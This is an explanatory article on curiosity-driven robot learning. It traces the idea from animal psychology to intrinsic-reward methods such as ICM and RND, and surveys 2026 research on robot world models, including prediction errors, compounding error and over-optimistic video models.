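# Curiosity-driven robot learning: predicting percepts and the effects of actions

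## What a curious robot is and where the idea came from

In curiosity-driven robot learning, a robot learns to predict what its sensors will detect next and what its own movements will change, and it receives reward for experience that improves those predictions. Most of the work belongs to developmental robotics, a field that takes theories of how children and young animals acquire skills and tries them out in machines. The idea took its present form in the early 1990s, though psychologists had already been debating curiosity in animals for decades.

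A robot arm sits on a table, with a camera above it, touch sensors in its fingertips and a wooden block within reach. The image, touch readings and joint angles that the sensors deliver at any moment make up a percept. The arm's program contains a forward model, a learned function that predicts the next percept from the current one and a proposed movement. At first the model's predictions are worthless, because it has not been trained on any data.

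Suppose that, after some practice, the arm is about to push the block from the left, and the forward model predicts that the block will slide five centimetres. After the push, the camera shows that the block slid two centimetres and turned a little, because the finger struck it off centre. The prediction error is the distance between the predicted percept and the real one. A learning algorithm adjusts the forward model to reduce the error on similar pushes, and the program tests the old and new models on the same stored experience. The robot's reward is the amount by which the new model improves on the old one. The program uses this reward to adjust the policy, the rule by which the robot chooses its next action from what it has perceived.

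Schmidhuber's *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006) sets out the same cycle in seven steps. His version scores the predictor before and after training in every round, ideally on everything the robot has perceived so far. This takes a lot of computation, and he concedes that all the systems built by then took shortcuts.

As the cycle repeats, the forward model learns to predict pushes well. Further pushes then improve it very little, so they bring little reward. Tipping the block onto its edge now brings more, because the model still predicts tipping badly but can learn to predict it. The arm therefore moves on to tipping, although nothing in its program specifies that action.

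The robot adjusts its policy through reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions bring reward. In the standard account, given in Barto's *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012), the learner receives a numerical reward at each time step and tries to maximize the total reward it expects in the future, usually with later rewards counting for less. An arm might therefore spend several movements dragging the block back from the table's edge for no immediate reward, because it can learn more with the block in the middle.

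An extrinsic reward is a score that people define for achieving a task, such as a point for every stack of blocks a robot arm finishes. Schmidhuber also counts as extrinsic the negative score, a stand-in for pain, that a robot gets for bumping into a wall. An intrinsic reward is a score the robot computes from its own learning, without reference to a task, like the improvement in the block example. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the same difference in people with two students who do the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade.

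The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is less clear than the homework example suggests, and Barto admits that a formal distinction is hard to pin down. The machinery that computes either reward is inside the robot, much as an animal's reward system is inside its brain, and engineers write the rules for both, so neither location nor authorship separates them. The difference is that engineers leave the stack of blocks out of the rule for the intrinsic reward. The reinforcement-learning algorithm handles both numbers in the same way, so an engineer can add them together and train one policy to maximize the sum.

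### Why infant play suggested it

The case for building a robot without a task came from watching babies. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) starts from the observation that infants develop gradually. They roll over before they crawl, and stand only once they can crawl and sit. Their development is also largely self-directed. Adults can help, but a baby offered a particular toy may well prefer a bunch of keys or a magazine. Babies mostly do these things for their own sake, not to solve a practical problem, and the skills they pick up are useful later for problems that nobody could have foreseen.

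Roboticists had already made learning gradual by hand, for example by training a robot on very short sentences before giving it subordinate clauses. Oudeyer and colleagues object that this does not scale, because each task needs its own series of easier versions and its own reward function, and a robot that keeps learning all its life would need thousands of them. They add that engineers are poor judges of what is easy for a learning machine, and a version of the task that looks simpler to a person is often harder for the robot. A robot that found its own order of learning would spare people from designing these series and judging what is easy.

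The thesis is that a machine could acquire general abilities, without a separate reward for each, by learning to predict its percepts and the effects of its actions and by seeking experience that improves those predictions. It does not specify which abilities the machine will acquire, so a robot arm might become expert at something of little use, such as knocking blocks onto the floor.

### Three claims that need separating

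People who write about curious robots tend to conflate the claims that curiosity speeds learning, that it can replace task rewards, and that it leads to human-like intelligence. Evidence for one of these claims provides little support for the others.

The claim about speed is the most modest and the easiest to test. An experimenter can give two copies of a robot the same task, add an intrinsic reward to one of them, and count the trials each needs. Schmidhuber reports that his experiments up to 2006 had shown that curiosity can speed up the collection of extrinsic reward. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues, 2014) describes work by Zahedi and colleagues, who combined a task reward with an intrinsic one based on how much a robot's past sensor readings reveal about its future ones. Zahedi's group recommended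 the combination only for hard tasks, where it sped up learning but led to lower final performance. A robot can also improve its forward model quickly without getting better at anything its owner cares about.

The best argument that curiosity can replace task rewards is a thought experiment in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018). A baby of eight or nine months sees a box of sweets on top of the kitchen furniture. Rewarding the baby only for getting the sweets would teach it nothing, because nothing it can do at that age will get them. A substitute reward, such as one for reducing the distance between hand and box, would mislead the baby, because it favours crawling to the furniture and reaching up, when the solution is to go away and fetch a chair. The baby does better to forget the sweets and play. Some months later it can walk, push chairs and climb on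 them, and getting the sweets has become an ordinary problem.

This is a good argument, but it applies more narrowly than the slogan suggests, to tasks where rewards are rare or deceptive. Where every small improvement raises the score, ordinary reinforcement learning can learn from the score, and the case for ignoring it is much weaker. Curiosity also replaces the task reward only during the months of play. Afterwards, the baby still has to want something in particular, such as the sweets. Schmidhuber openly assumes that learning to predict the world is worth the effort, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity could harm the learner.

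The claim that curiosity could lead to human-like intelligence draws people to the field, but it has the least support. Baldassarre and colleagues write that researchers study intrinsic motivation in machines because they think it could lead to "truly intelligent artificial systems", meaning systems that keep improving their own skills and knowledge indefinitely. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* calls such mechanisms likely to be key to building autonomously intelligent systems. Both are statements of hope based on an analogy with people. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) note in *What is intrinsic motivation?* that psychologists have argued that intrinsic motivation is crucial to open-ended human development. Even if the psychologists are right that a human mind needs curiosity to develop, it does not follow that curiosity plus a forward model will produce one.

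In March 2018 Oudeyer, one of the field's leading figures, told Scientific American for its article *Intelligent Machines That Learn Like Children* that he completely disagreed with forecasts of human-level machines within ten or twenty years. In the same article, the roboticist Jun Tani said that a robot will not develop like a child unless somebody is prepared to look after it as caregivers look after children. Tani's objection is harder to get around than a disagreement about dates, because it concerns what a learner needs besides curiosity.

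### From animal laboratories to learning machines

In the middle of the twentieth century, Clark Hull's leading theory of motivation traced all behaviour back to bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Reward was the reduction of such a need, and anything else became rewarding only by association with it. Barto recounts animal findings that did not fit this theory. Hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, rats crossed electrified grids to reach somewhere new, and monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without a food reward, and he introduced the term intrinsic motivation.

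A follower of Hull could reply that exploring had become appealing because it had led to food in the past. But infants explore very soon after birth, before they have had time to form that association. Rewards learned by association also lose their appeal unless the original reward still follows now and then, whereas exploration stays appealing without this reinforcement. Robert White concluded in 1959 that animals have a built-in need to deal effectively with their surroundings. He called this need "effectance motivation" and called effective interaction "competence". Daniel Berlyne studied what makes a situation interesting and concluded that it was a moderate level of novelty, between the familiar and the bewildering.

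A 1957 experiment on rats comes close to a specification for a curious robot. William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise let rats run in a figure-eight track where the striped walls of one loop gave a moving rat a more complex view than those of the other. Rats that first preferred the simple loop often switched to the complex one, but rats rarely switched the other way. The experimenters inferred that an animal likes slightly more complexity than it is used to, and that the level it prefers keeps rising with experience.

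These earlier ideas were not precise enough to program, and neither was Jean Piaget's account of childhood learning. He described children as fitting new experience into the schemas they have (assimilation) and changing the schemas when it does not fit (accommodation). *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) credits him with explaining exploration this way but says his account lacks the formal detail needed for a computer implementation. There had been attempts in computing, such as Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM, which searched using hand-written rules for what counts as interesting.

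Two 1991 conference papers described a general method for making a controller curious. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) rewarded the controller wherever its predictor made errors. Later that year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment" and rewarded improvements in the predictor instead of its errors. Schmidhuber tested this second system in a small simulated world. Oudeyer and colleagues later complained that early work on artificial curiosity dealt only with such abstract problems and was never applied to a robot.

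Researchers began applying the idea to robots after 2000, when a workshop at Michigan State University brought together people who wanted to model mental development in machines. Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, then at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, put the predictor and its reward into a robot dog. Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and their colleagues connected the computing work with the psychology of White and Berlyne. They disagreed with Schmidhuber, who holds that the purpose of curiosity is to build an accurate model of the world. Barto, following White, thinks its purpose is to build a broad set of reusable skills, for which a robot needs only limited, local models of whatever matters to each skill. Researchers still divide intrinsic rewards along this line, into those based on knowledge and those based on competence.

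Among the main research groups, Schmidhuber's, first in Munich and then at the IDSIA institute in Switzerland, works on the general theory of curious learning machines. Oudeyer moved to Inria, the French national institute for computer science, where his group studies how robots choose what to practise. Barto's laboratory at Amherst uses reinforcement learning, and Gianluca Baldassarre's group at the National Research Council in Rome uses models of the brain. Angelo Cangelosi's group at Plymouth taught words and numbers to iCub, a child-sized humanoid that the Italian Institute of Technology built for research. Yukie Nagai, in Japan, studies how social behaviour might develop from reducing prediction error. Tani began at Sony and has since led work in Okinawa on how robots learn language. The European Commission has funded several joint projects, including IM-CLeVeR and PILLAR-Robots.

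From 2016 the idea spread into deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward. The systems Oudeyer lists from 2016 and 2017 mostly played video games in which points are rare, and one, by Pathak and colleagues, could work without the score. In 2025 and 2026 attention returned to world models, forward models detailed enough to predict many steps ahead, so that a robot can use them to test actions before taking them. Many of the new models learn from recorded video and do not choose their own experience, so they revive the predictor from the 1991 design more than the curiosity.

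## How a robot learns to predict what it will perceive

The arm's forward model takes in the present percept and an action, such as the motor commands for the next tenth of a second. It predicts either the whole next percept or only part of it, such as the block's new position. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) counts the environment's own dynamics as part of a world model, so a full model of the table must also predict changes the robot didn't cause, such as the motion of a ball that somebody else set rolling.

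Nobody has to label the training data, because the robot's sensors record the correct answer a moment after each prediction. A loss function turns the prediction error into a single number, and the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce that number.

### Four pushes of a block

Suppose a block moves 0.8 cm for every centimetre of push. The forward model has the right form, since it multiplies the length of the push by a coefficient, but the coefficient starts at 0.5. For a 10 cm push, the model predicts that the block will move 5 cm. The camera shows that it moved 8 cm, so the error is 3 cm.

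Let the loss be half the squared error, which is 4.5 here. The algorithm computes the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as the coefficient changes. The slope is minus the error times the length of the push, or −3 × 10 = −30. Because the slope is negative, a larger coefficient would lower the loss. The algorithm multiplies the slope by a learning rate of 0.005 to get −0.15, then subtracts this from the coefficient, which rises to 0.65. Three more pushes of 10 cm go as follows.

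| Push | Coefficient before | Predicted (cm) | Observed (cm) | Error (cm) | Coefficient after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 7.25 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.7625 |
| 4 | 0.7625 | 7.625 | 8 | 0.375 | 0.78125 |

The error halves each time because every update multiplies it by 1 minus the learning rate times the square of the push length, here 1 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.5. With 5 cm pushes, the same learning rate would remove only an eighth of the error per push. With 20 cm pushes, the factor is −1, so the prediction would alternate between too short and too long by the same amount and never improve. Engineers therefore have to fit the learning rate to the data, usually by trial and error.

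A single coefficient cannot describe what happens when the block reaches the edge of the tabletop, however many pushes the robot makes. Practical forward models are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, which can represent features such as edges and corners. The algorithm computes a slope for each parameter and averages the slopes over batches of stored experience, but each update follows the same rule as the updates in the table.

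### What one percept leaves out

The present percept sometimes contains too little information to predict the next one, so the robot's model also needs some record of the past. For example, a single photograph of a rolling ball does not show how fast the ball is moving, and an arm reaching across the table may hide a block from the camera.

The simplest record of what a robot has perceived is its last few camera frames. A recurrent network instead keeps a list of numbers, which it recomputes at every step from the old list, the new percept and the latest action. Its predictions depend on this list as well as on the percept. If storing the position of a block that is hidden from view improves later predictions, training will tend to make the network store it, because better predictions lower the loss. Ha and Schmidhuber built a world model around such a network in 2018.

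More memory does not always help in practice. *Counterfactual World Models*, a November 2026 preprint by Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and Yann LeCun, tests predictors on a simulated robot hand under hidden disturbances. Half of the disturbances' variance persisted from one step to the next, and past frames should have revealed that part. But going from one frame to three changed the predictor's score by between −2.3 and +2.1 percentage points, so the networks made little use of the information in the earlier frames.

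### Pixels, latent states and distributions

A model that predicts pixels can use the camera's images as its target, and people can look at its predictions to see what is wrong. But it also has to predict every shadow and reflection. If a small block fills one per cent of the image, errors in the background can easily outweigh errors about the block.

A model that predicts latent states leaves much of this out. An encoder network compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and the forward model predicts the next one. LeCun proposed a family of such systems, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), in 2022. In the robot version described in *ActField* (2026), the predictor receives the current latent state and the action, and the loss is the distance between its prediction and the encoder's output for the real next image, so the system never has to generate an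 image. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) gives the usual reason for this approach, that the network doesn't have to use capacity on changing light and shifting backgrounds.

*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) describes one way the method can fail. If the encoder gives every image the same latent state, the model predicts the next state perfectly and the loss is zero, even though it has learned nothing. Some researchers prevent this by training the encoder beforehand on other images and then freezing it. Others train the encoder along with the predictor and add a second task, such as inferring from two successive latent states which action came between them.

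*RoboJEPA* (2026) shows how a robot uses such a model to act. A person supplies an image of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf. The program generates many sequences of actions, uses the forward model to predict the latent state each would lead to, and scores each sequence by how close that state is to the goal image's latent state. It then generates new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process for several rounds. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, Meta's model of this kind, takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, which is still slow for a single movement but much faster than the roughly 4 minutes needed to plan with generated pixels.

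An encoder trained on general video may discard information a robot needs, such as whether a lid is screwed tight, and nobody can spot the omission by looking at the list of numbers the encoder outputs.

Both kinds of model predict poorly when the same action can have different results. Suppose a finger strikes the block's corner, and the block swings 4 cm to the left in half the trials and 4 cm to the right in the rest. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two positions, which is straight ahead, where the block never goes. In a predicted image, the average looks like a faint block in each position.

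One remedy is to predict a distribution. The network can output a spread along with its best guess, and the loss becomes the squared error divided by twice the squared spread, plus the logarithm of the spread. For misses of 4 cm, a spread of 1 cm gives a loss of 8, a spread of 4 cm gives about 1.9, and a spread of 10 cm gives about 2.4. Training therefore favours a spread that matches the typical size of the misses. However, the distribution still peaks straight ahead. Generative video models avoid this by drawing samples, so one run shows the block on the left and another shows it on the right. *VJEPA* (2026) makes latent prediction probabilistic too, but according to *From Generation to Simulation*, only theory and toy experiments support this approach so far.

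### Inferring the action from its effect

An inverse model infers an action from the percepts before and after it. For the block, the inverse of the learned rule divides the desired distance by 0.8, so moving the block 6 cm takes a push of 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 cm. A robot with a good inverse model can compute the action for a desired effect without searching through candidates.

Inverse models are harder to define than forward models because several actions can have the same effect. For example, a robot arm can reach a cup by going around either side of an obstacle, but a network that averages the two routes will steer the arm into the obstacle. Some actions, such as pressing slightly harder on a wall, also have no observable effect. The inverse task is useful for training encoders because the latent state must contain whatever the action changed in order for the network to infer the action, but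 can omit things the action doesn't affect, such as clouds outside the window.

### Why contact comes later

A robot usually learns to predict its own motion before it learns to predict what happens to the things it touches, partly because it gets more data about its own motion. Every movement yields an example of how motor commands change joint angles, but a robot that waves its arm may touch a block only once in a hundred movements. The robot also measures its joint angles directly, whereas it has to infer the block's weight and the friction beneath it from how the block moves.

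The effects of contact also change abruptly. When the arm moves freely, a slightly different motor command puts it in a slightly different place, so a network can predict the result of a new command from similar ones it has tried. Near the block, a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the finger hits or misses, and the results are very different. The network therefore learns little about near misses from examples of hits.

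Cameras make this worse because they show contact poorly. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, reports that most tests stick to reaching, pushing and moving rigid objects, and that scores based on vision alone miss failures such as slip and jamming. A sense of touch could help detect these failures, but most large models lack one.

### Errors that grow over many steps

To predict further ahead, a program feeds each predicted percept back into the forward model, for as many steps as the plan requires. After the third push in the table, the model is wrong by 0.375 cm on a 10 cm push. If it predicts twenty such pushes in the same direction, it misplaces the block by 7.5 cm.

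In that mild case, errors only add up. Often an error at one step also enlarges the next one. For example, if the imagined block sits a little to the left of the real one, the imagined finger strikes it off centre and spins it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough formula for this compounding error. If each step adds an error of at most ε and can multiply existing errors by a factor L greater than 1, the error after H steps can grow to about ε × L^H / (L − 1). With ε at 1 mm and L at 1.2, the error can reach about 19 cm after twenty steps. If L is below 1, as when the block slides into a groove that always guides it to the same place, old errors shrink and the total stays within a few millimetres.

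A robot that plans with such a model searches for the action sequence with the best predicted result, but among thousands of candidates, some look good only because the model's predictions are wrong. The more sequences the robot compares, the more likely it is to pick one of these.

Engineers can partly limit the errors that build up when a model uses its own predictions as inputs. They can keep imagined sequences short and plan again after every action. They can also train several models on the same data and distrust predictions on which the models disagree. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) trains the model on a weighted sum of its errors one step ahead, two steps ahead and further, so that accuracy over a sequence counts during training. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) avoided feeding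 predictions back into the model by having it take a whole sequence of actions and output the final result directly. The drawback is that there are far more sequences than single actions to learn about.

### Robot world models in 2026

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly to movements without predicting their effects. World action models also predict these effects. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) defines them as models that predict future states in connection with actions and use those predictions to choose or learn what to do.

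Robot models that predict future percepts and generate actions come in two main designs, which *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) compares. In a cascaded model, a video generator predicts how the scene should change, and a separate inverse model infers the necessary actions from the predicted frames. In a joint model, one network produces both the future frames and the actions, so what it learns from predicting also shapes how it acts. Some models of either kind predict latent states to reduce computation. For instance, *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) predicts the future in the latent space of a frozen encoder and passes the result to the part that generates movements.

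Speed is a weakness of world action models. The model DreamZero makes about seven predictions per second, while ordinary robot controllers run at around fifty, according to *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*, The Decoder's article on a survey of about a hundred papers by Wang and colleagues. Wang's group also found no study that compared the designs under equal conditions. *OpenWAM* (2026) has since compared three families of design using the same training and testing procedure, on eight simulated benchmarks and real robots.

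The largest experiment in learning from people is DreamDojo, an Nvidia world model that takes a robot's motor commands and generates video of what follows. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained it on 44,711 hours of video, nearly all of it first-person footage of everyday activities. Such video has no record of motor commands, so the team first trained a kind of inverse model. It compresses the difference between two successive frames into 32 numbers, and a second network must reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and those numbers. Since 32 numbers cannot hold a whole image, they mainly describe what moved. The team calls them latent actions, and the world model learned from them as if they were commands. For each new robot, the team then replaced the layer that reads actions and continued training on recordings from that robot.

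In one set of tests with objects and actions absent from the robot's own data, training on human video without action labels was no better than skipping that stage. Using latent actions as labels gave about three quarters of the improvement that measured hand positions gave. The whole improvement was small, around half a decibel on a standard measure of image similarity, or roughly a tenth less squared pixel error. Human judges saw a larger difference when twelve volunteers compared the larger DreamDojo model with the video generator it started from, after both had trained on the same robot. They preferred DreamDojo's physics in 73.5 per cent of comparisons.

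To reach real-time speed, Gao and colleagues trained a faster copy that generates nearly 11 frames per second. To counter compounding error in another way, they made the copy continue from its own earlier frames, errors included, during part of this training, as it would in use. The copy generated frames for a minute with image scores only moderately lower than the original's.

### When the video shows a grasp that never happened

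A world model can generate a convincing video that is wrong about what the robot's actions would do. To test for this in *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 335 episodes of real robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. They gave each model the first image and the recorded actions, had it generate the rest of the video, and compared the result with the real footage. The test episodes that people operated last about two minutes each, and around 40 per cent of the attempts in them fail.

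All seven models predicted the position of the arm more accurately than that of the object it was handling. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot G2 robot, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the arm's position and 45.4 for the object's. An older model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. These scores were measured after training, so we can't infer from them which skill the models learned first, but they fit the expectation that contact is harder to predict. In one episode, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the generated video shows it picking the fruit up. In another, the generated arm moves almost correctly, but a drawer that should be closed stays open.

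Scores also fell over time. Cosmos 3 dropped from 54.0 over the first 30 seconds to 26.6 over full episodes, and DreamDojo from 50.6 to 27.1. The best model on this robot, GE-Sim 2.0, dropped only from 73.9 to 63.3. It receives the arm's planned position as a map drawn onto the image, which may explain its lead. But its earlier training also included a closely related robot, and Duan and colleagues do not claim to have separated the two effects.

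The training data plausibly explain why the model predicts a successful grasp when the gripper misses. Most robot datasets consist of demonstrations by skilled operators, in which a gripper that closes near a fruit nearly always lifts it. A model can therefore achieve a low loss on these data by predicting that the fruit rises whenever the gripper closes, even if it ignores exactly where the fingers are. The error shows up only when the gripper closes off target, for example two centimetres to one side.

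Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this bias and tried to correct it. They spoiled successful demonstrations in controlled ways, with a weak grip, an early release or an overshoot, then ran each altered sequence to check whether it failed. On one group of simulated tasks, a released world model gave a success-like score to 79 per cent of the sequences that failed. After more training on the original data, the figure was 80 per cent. Adding the spoiled demonstrations to the training data lowered it to an average of 38 per cent over four runs. On a physical arm, the number of failures that the model predicted as near-successes fell from 27 to 10 out of 30.

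A lower figure alone proves little, because a model that predicts failure every time would score perfectly. Xu's group found something close to this on another set of tasks, where the model was rarely optimistic but misjudged 99 per cent of the successes. On the first set, the repair did improve the model's ability to tell success from failure, but false alarms rose from 31 to 38 per cent of successful attempts.

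The most useful result for curious robots is that some kinds of failure teach a model more than others. With the number of failures held equal, those made by altering a successful demonstration separated the model's scores for success and failure by 0.124, compared with only 0.014 for those freshly collected while the robot followed its usual policy. WorldOracle gives similar evidence, since about 20 per cent of the attempts in its AgiBot training set were failed or clumsy, yet the models trained on it still had trouble. Seeing two different actions from the same starting point, one of which works, seems to teach a model more than simply seeing many failures. A robot at play could produce such pairs by repeating an action with small changes, if something led it to do so.

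### What another action would have caused

Even a forward model trained on ideal data can miss conditions specific to one push. Suppose the coefficient for the block has reached 0.8, and a 10 cm push moves it 7 cm instead of the predicted 8 because a cable behind it is pulling it back. If the push had been 5 cm instead, the model would still predict a movement of 4 cm, which is right on average but ignores the cable.

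*Counterfactual World Models* proposes estimating what a different action would have done by taking the observed outcome, adding the model's prediction for the different action, and subtracting its prediction for the action taken. For the block, this gives 7 + 4 − 8 = 3 cm, which is correct if the cable holds the block back by 1 cm with both actions. The method needs only two predictions from the existing model and no new training. The preprint's example is a boat in an unseen current, where the drift observed on one heading is used to correct the prediction for another.

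The rule rests on an assumption that no amount of recorded data can confirm. If two actions both have outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, an event that gave 0.9 under one action might have given 0.9 under the other, or 0.1. The records would look identical either way, because each event shows the result of only one action. Balestriero and his colleagues use physics to support the assumption. When the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, their effects over a short time add, and their influence on each other grows only with the square of the duration. They prove that the share of the disturbance's effect that the rule gets wrong shrinks with the square of the time step.

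In four simulators, the predictions explained 38 to 46 per cent of the variance without the correction and 86 to 96 per cent with it. In a fifth, which simulated an underwater vehicle, it took sixteen times more data to do as well. The team also tested whether the program could find, after a surprise, the action that would have reached a goal. It succeeded in 35 to 69 per cent of events, compared with 14 to 23 per cent for a planner that had the true simulator but did not take into account what had just happened. HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* lists the uses Balestriero envisages: retrying after a failure, adapting to a lasting fault, and telling a bad decision from bad luck.

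The correction fails when the disturbance scales the action. If the block fell short because the finger slipped, moving it only 0.7 cm per centimetre of push, a 5 cm push would have moved it 3.5 cm, but the rule would still give 3 cm. In a simulated hand with this type of fault, the corrected predictions were worse than the uncorrected ones. They also failed in a task where a pusher might or might not touch a block, even with exact averages from the simulator in place of a learned model. This failure matters because contact is what a robot arm most needs to predict. All of these tests were in simulation. For manipulation, *WhatIf* (2026) instead uses a model that first infers hidden physical properties and then applies them to every candidate action, but it leaves open whether this beats an equally powerful ordinary predictor.

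## Rewarding the robot for being surprised

Training reduces the forward model's prediction error, but that error can also serve as a reward. A robot that gets more reward when its model predicts badly will look for actions with unexpected results, which give the model new data. This surprise reward is the oldest form of artificial curiosity. It rests on the assumption that a large error means the model can still learn something.

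Schmidhuber used this reward in the first of his two 1991 papers. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, give his formula in modern notation. With slightly simpler symbols, it is

r = ‖M(s, a) − s′‖

Here s is the present state, a is the action, M(s, a) is the forward model's predicted next state, and s′ is the state that actually follows. The bars stand for the length of the difference. If the model misplaces the block by 3 cm along the table and 4 cm across it, the reward is 5. In the original program, as Schmidhuber explained later that year, part of the network learned to predict the size of the coming error, and the controller chose actions to make that predicted error large.

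Later systems usually square the distance. The four 10 cm pushes in the earlier table would then earn 9, 2.25, 0.56 and 0.14.

To train the policy, the program records the reward after each step as the robot acts for a few hundred steps. For every action, it adds up the rewards that followed, giving later ones less weight. It compares this total with an estimate from a second network, the critic, which learns how much reward usually follows from a given state. If the critic's estimate was 5 and the total after a push was 9, the program makes pushing more likely in similar states; if the total was only 2, it makes pushing less likely. The program also trains the forward model on the robot's experience, then repeats the cycle.

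### Predicting only what the actions affect

Errors in predicting raw pixels make a poor reward. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the learner stays curious about the leaves, although they don't affect it. Pathak's group wanted a reward that responds only to things the learner controls and things that can affect it, such as a vehicle somebody else is driving.

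Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) has three parts. An encoder, written φ, compresses each percept into 288 numbers. An inverse model takes the encodings of two successive percepts and infers which action came between them. A forward model takes the first encoding and the action, and predicts the second encoding. The reward is

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the predicted encoding, φ(s′) is the real one, and η sets the scale. With η at 1, this is the same half squared error that served as the loss for the block. The forward model's training therefore lowers the very number that the policy's training tries to raise.

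The inverse model keeps the leaves from affecting the reward. According to *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), the encoder in ICM is trained only on the inverse model's errors, not the forward model's. Leaves, like the clouds in the earlier example, don't help the inverse model infer the action, so the encoder isn't trained to represent them.

ICM has no reason to represent the leaves, but it still could, so Pathak and his colleagues tested it with a distraction. They used a first-person video game in which the player must find a vest in one of nine rooms, and they filled 40 per cent of the image with white noise. The learner with ICM still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted pixels did badly, although it had solved the same task without the noise. With a clean image and a more distant starting point, ICM found the vest in 66 per cent of runs and the pixel version in none,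 but each method had only three runs. When the team replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, the learner never reached the goal, so the benefit did not come simply from adding extra reward.

For a robot arm, the encoder may leave out too much. The arm's movement is visible to the camera and may be enough to reveal the motor command, so the encoder could omit the block that the robot should be learning about. The encoder also gains little from representing a person's hand entering the workspace, which can affect the robot but is not under its control. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) raise the general concern in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that these features may miss important things the learner cannot immediately affect.

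### Novelty without actions

Random Network Distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a few months later, changes what the robot has to predict. Two networks receive the same percept. The first, the target, has random parameters that never change, so it turns each percept into a fixed but meaningless list of numbers. The second, the predictor, trains on the robot's percepts to produce the same list. The reward is the squared distance between the two lists:

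r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. The predictor does well on percepts similar to those it has trained on and badly on others, so the distance indicates how unfamiliar a percept is. Burda's group checked this with handwritten digits. They trained predictors mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit a predictor had trained on, the smaller its error on new ones.

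RND's formula does not include the action, so it rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar states, whether or not the robot could have predicted how its actions would lead to them. Suppose the robot has often seen the block at the 8 cm mark. The forward model predicts that a push will move the block to 5 cm, but it moves to 8 cm. ICM can reward this push because the model was wrong about its effect, while RND gives almost no reward because the resulting image is familiar. If somebody then puts a red cup on the table while the arm is still, RND gives a large reward for a change the robot did not cause.

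Burda's group had a good reason to give up predicting effects. They list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the outcome, a model that is too simple or lacks information, and training that fails to find the best parameters. Only the first is a reason to explore. RND removes the second, because the target has one definite output for each percept, and the third, because the predictor can be a network capable of computing that output.

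The method did well in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are rare. Without using the game's score, the learner consistently found more than half of the rooms. The rewards jumped when the character picked up an object, but also when it narrowly escaped an enemy or lost a life. A robot trained this way could get a large reward for an accident, if accidents are rare.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two serious drawbacks. The engineer must initialise the random network properly, and the reward disappears as the predictor learns to match that network even on new percepts.

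Researchers still compare new methods with ICM and RND. Hou, An and Du (2025) use both as baselines in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. Bhaskara and Wang compare their method with plain prediction error, visit counts and RND, but leave out ICM because they regard it as prediction error in a different feature space. Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) cite both methods in *Learning to See through Action* but don't run them. Other papers build on the two methods. *Sensorimotor World Models* uses ICM's inverse model to train a world model. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies RND by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, to make the rewards more consistent.

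### A reward that fades

In most video games, the same achievement earns the same score throughout training. With a surprise reward, the first push of the block earns 9 and the fourth earns 0.14, so by the time the policy has learned to push, pushing earns almost nothing. Up to a point, the method is meant to do this. Schmidhuber described the controller as getting bored with what it can predict and moving on.

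The changing reward makes reinforcement learning harder, though. The critic estimates future reward from past reward, so after the first push it may predict a reward of 9 for a push that will earn 2.25. As a result, the policy is always adjusting to outdated rewards.

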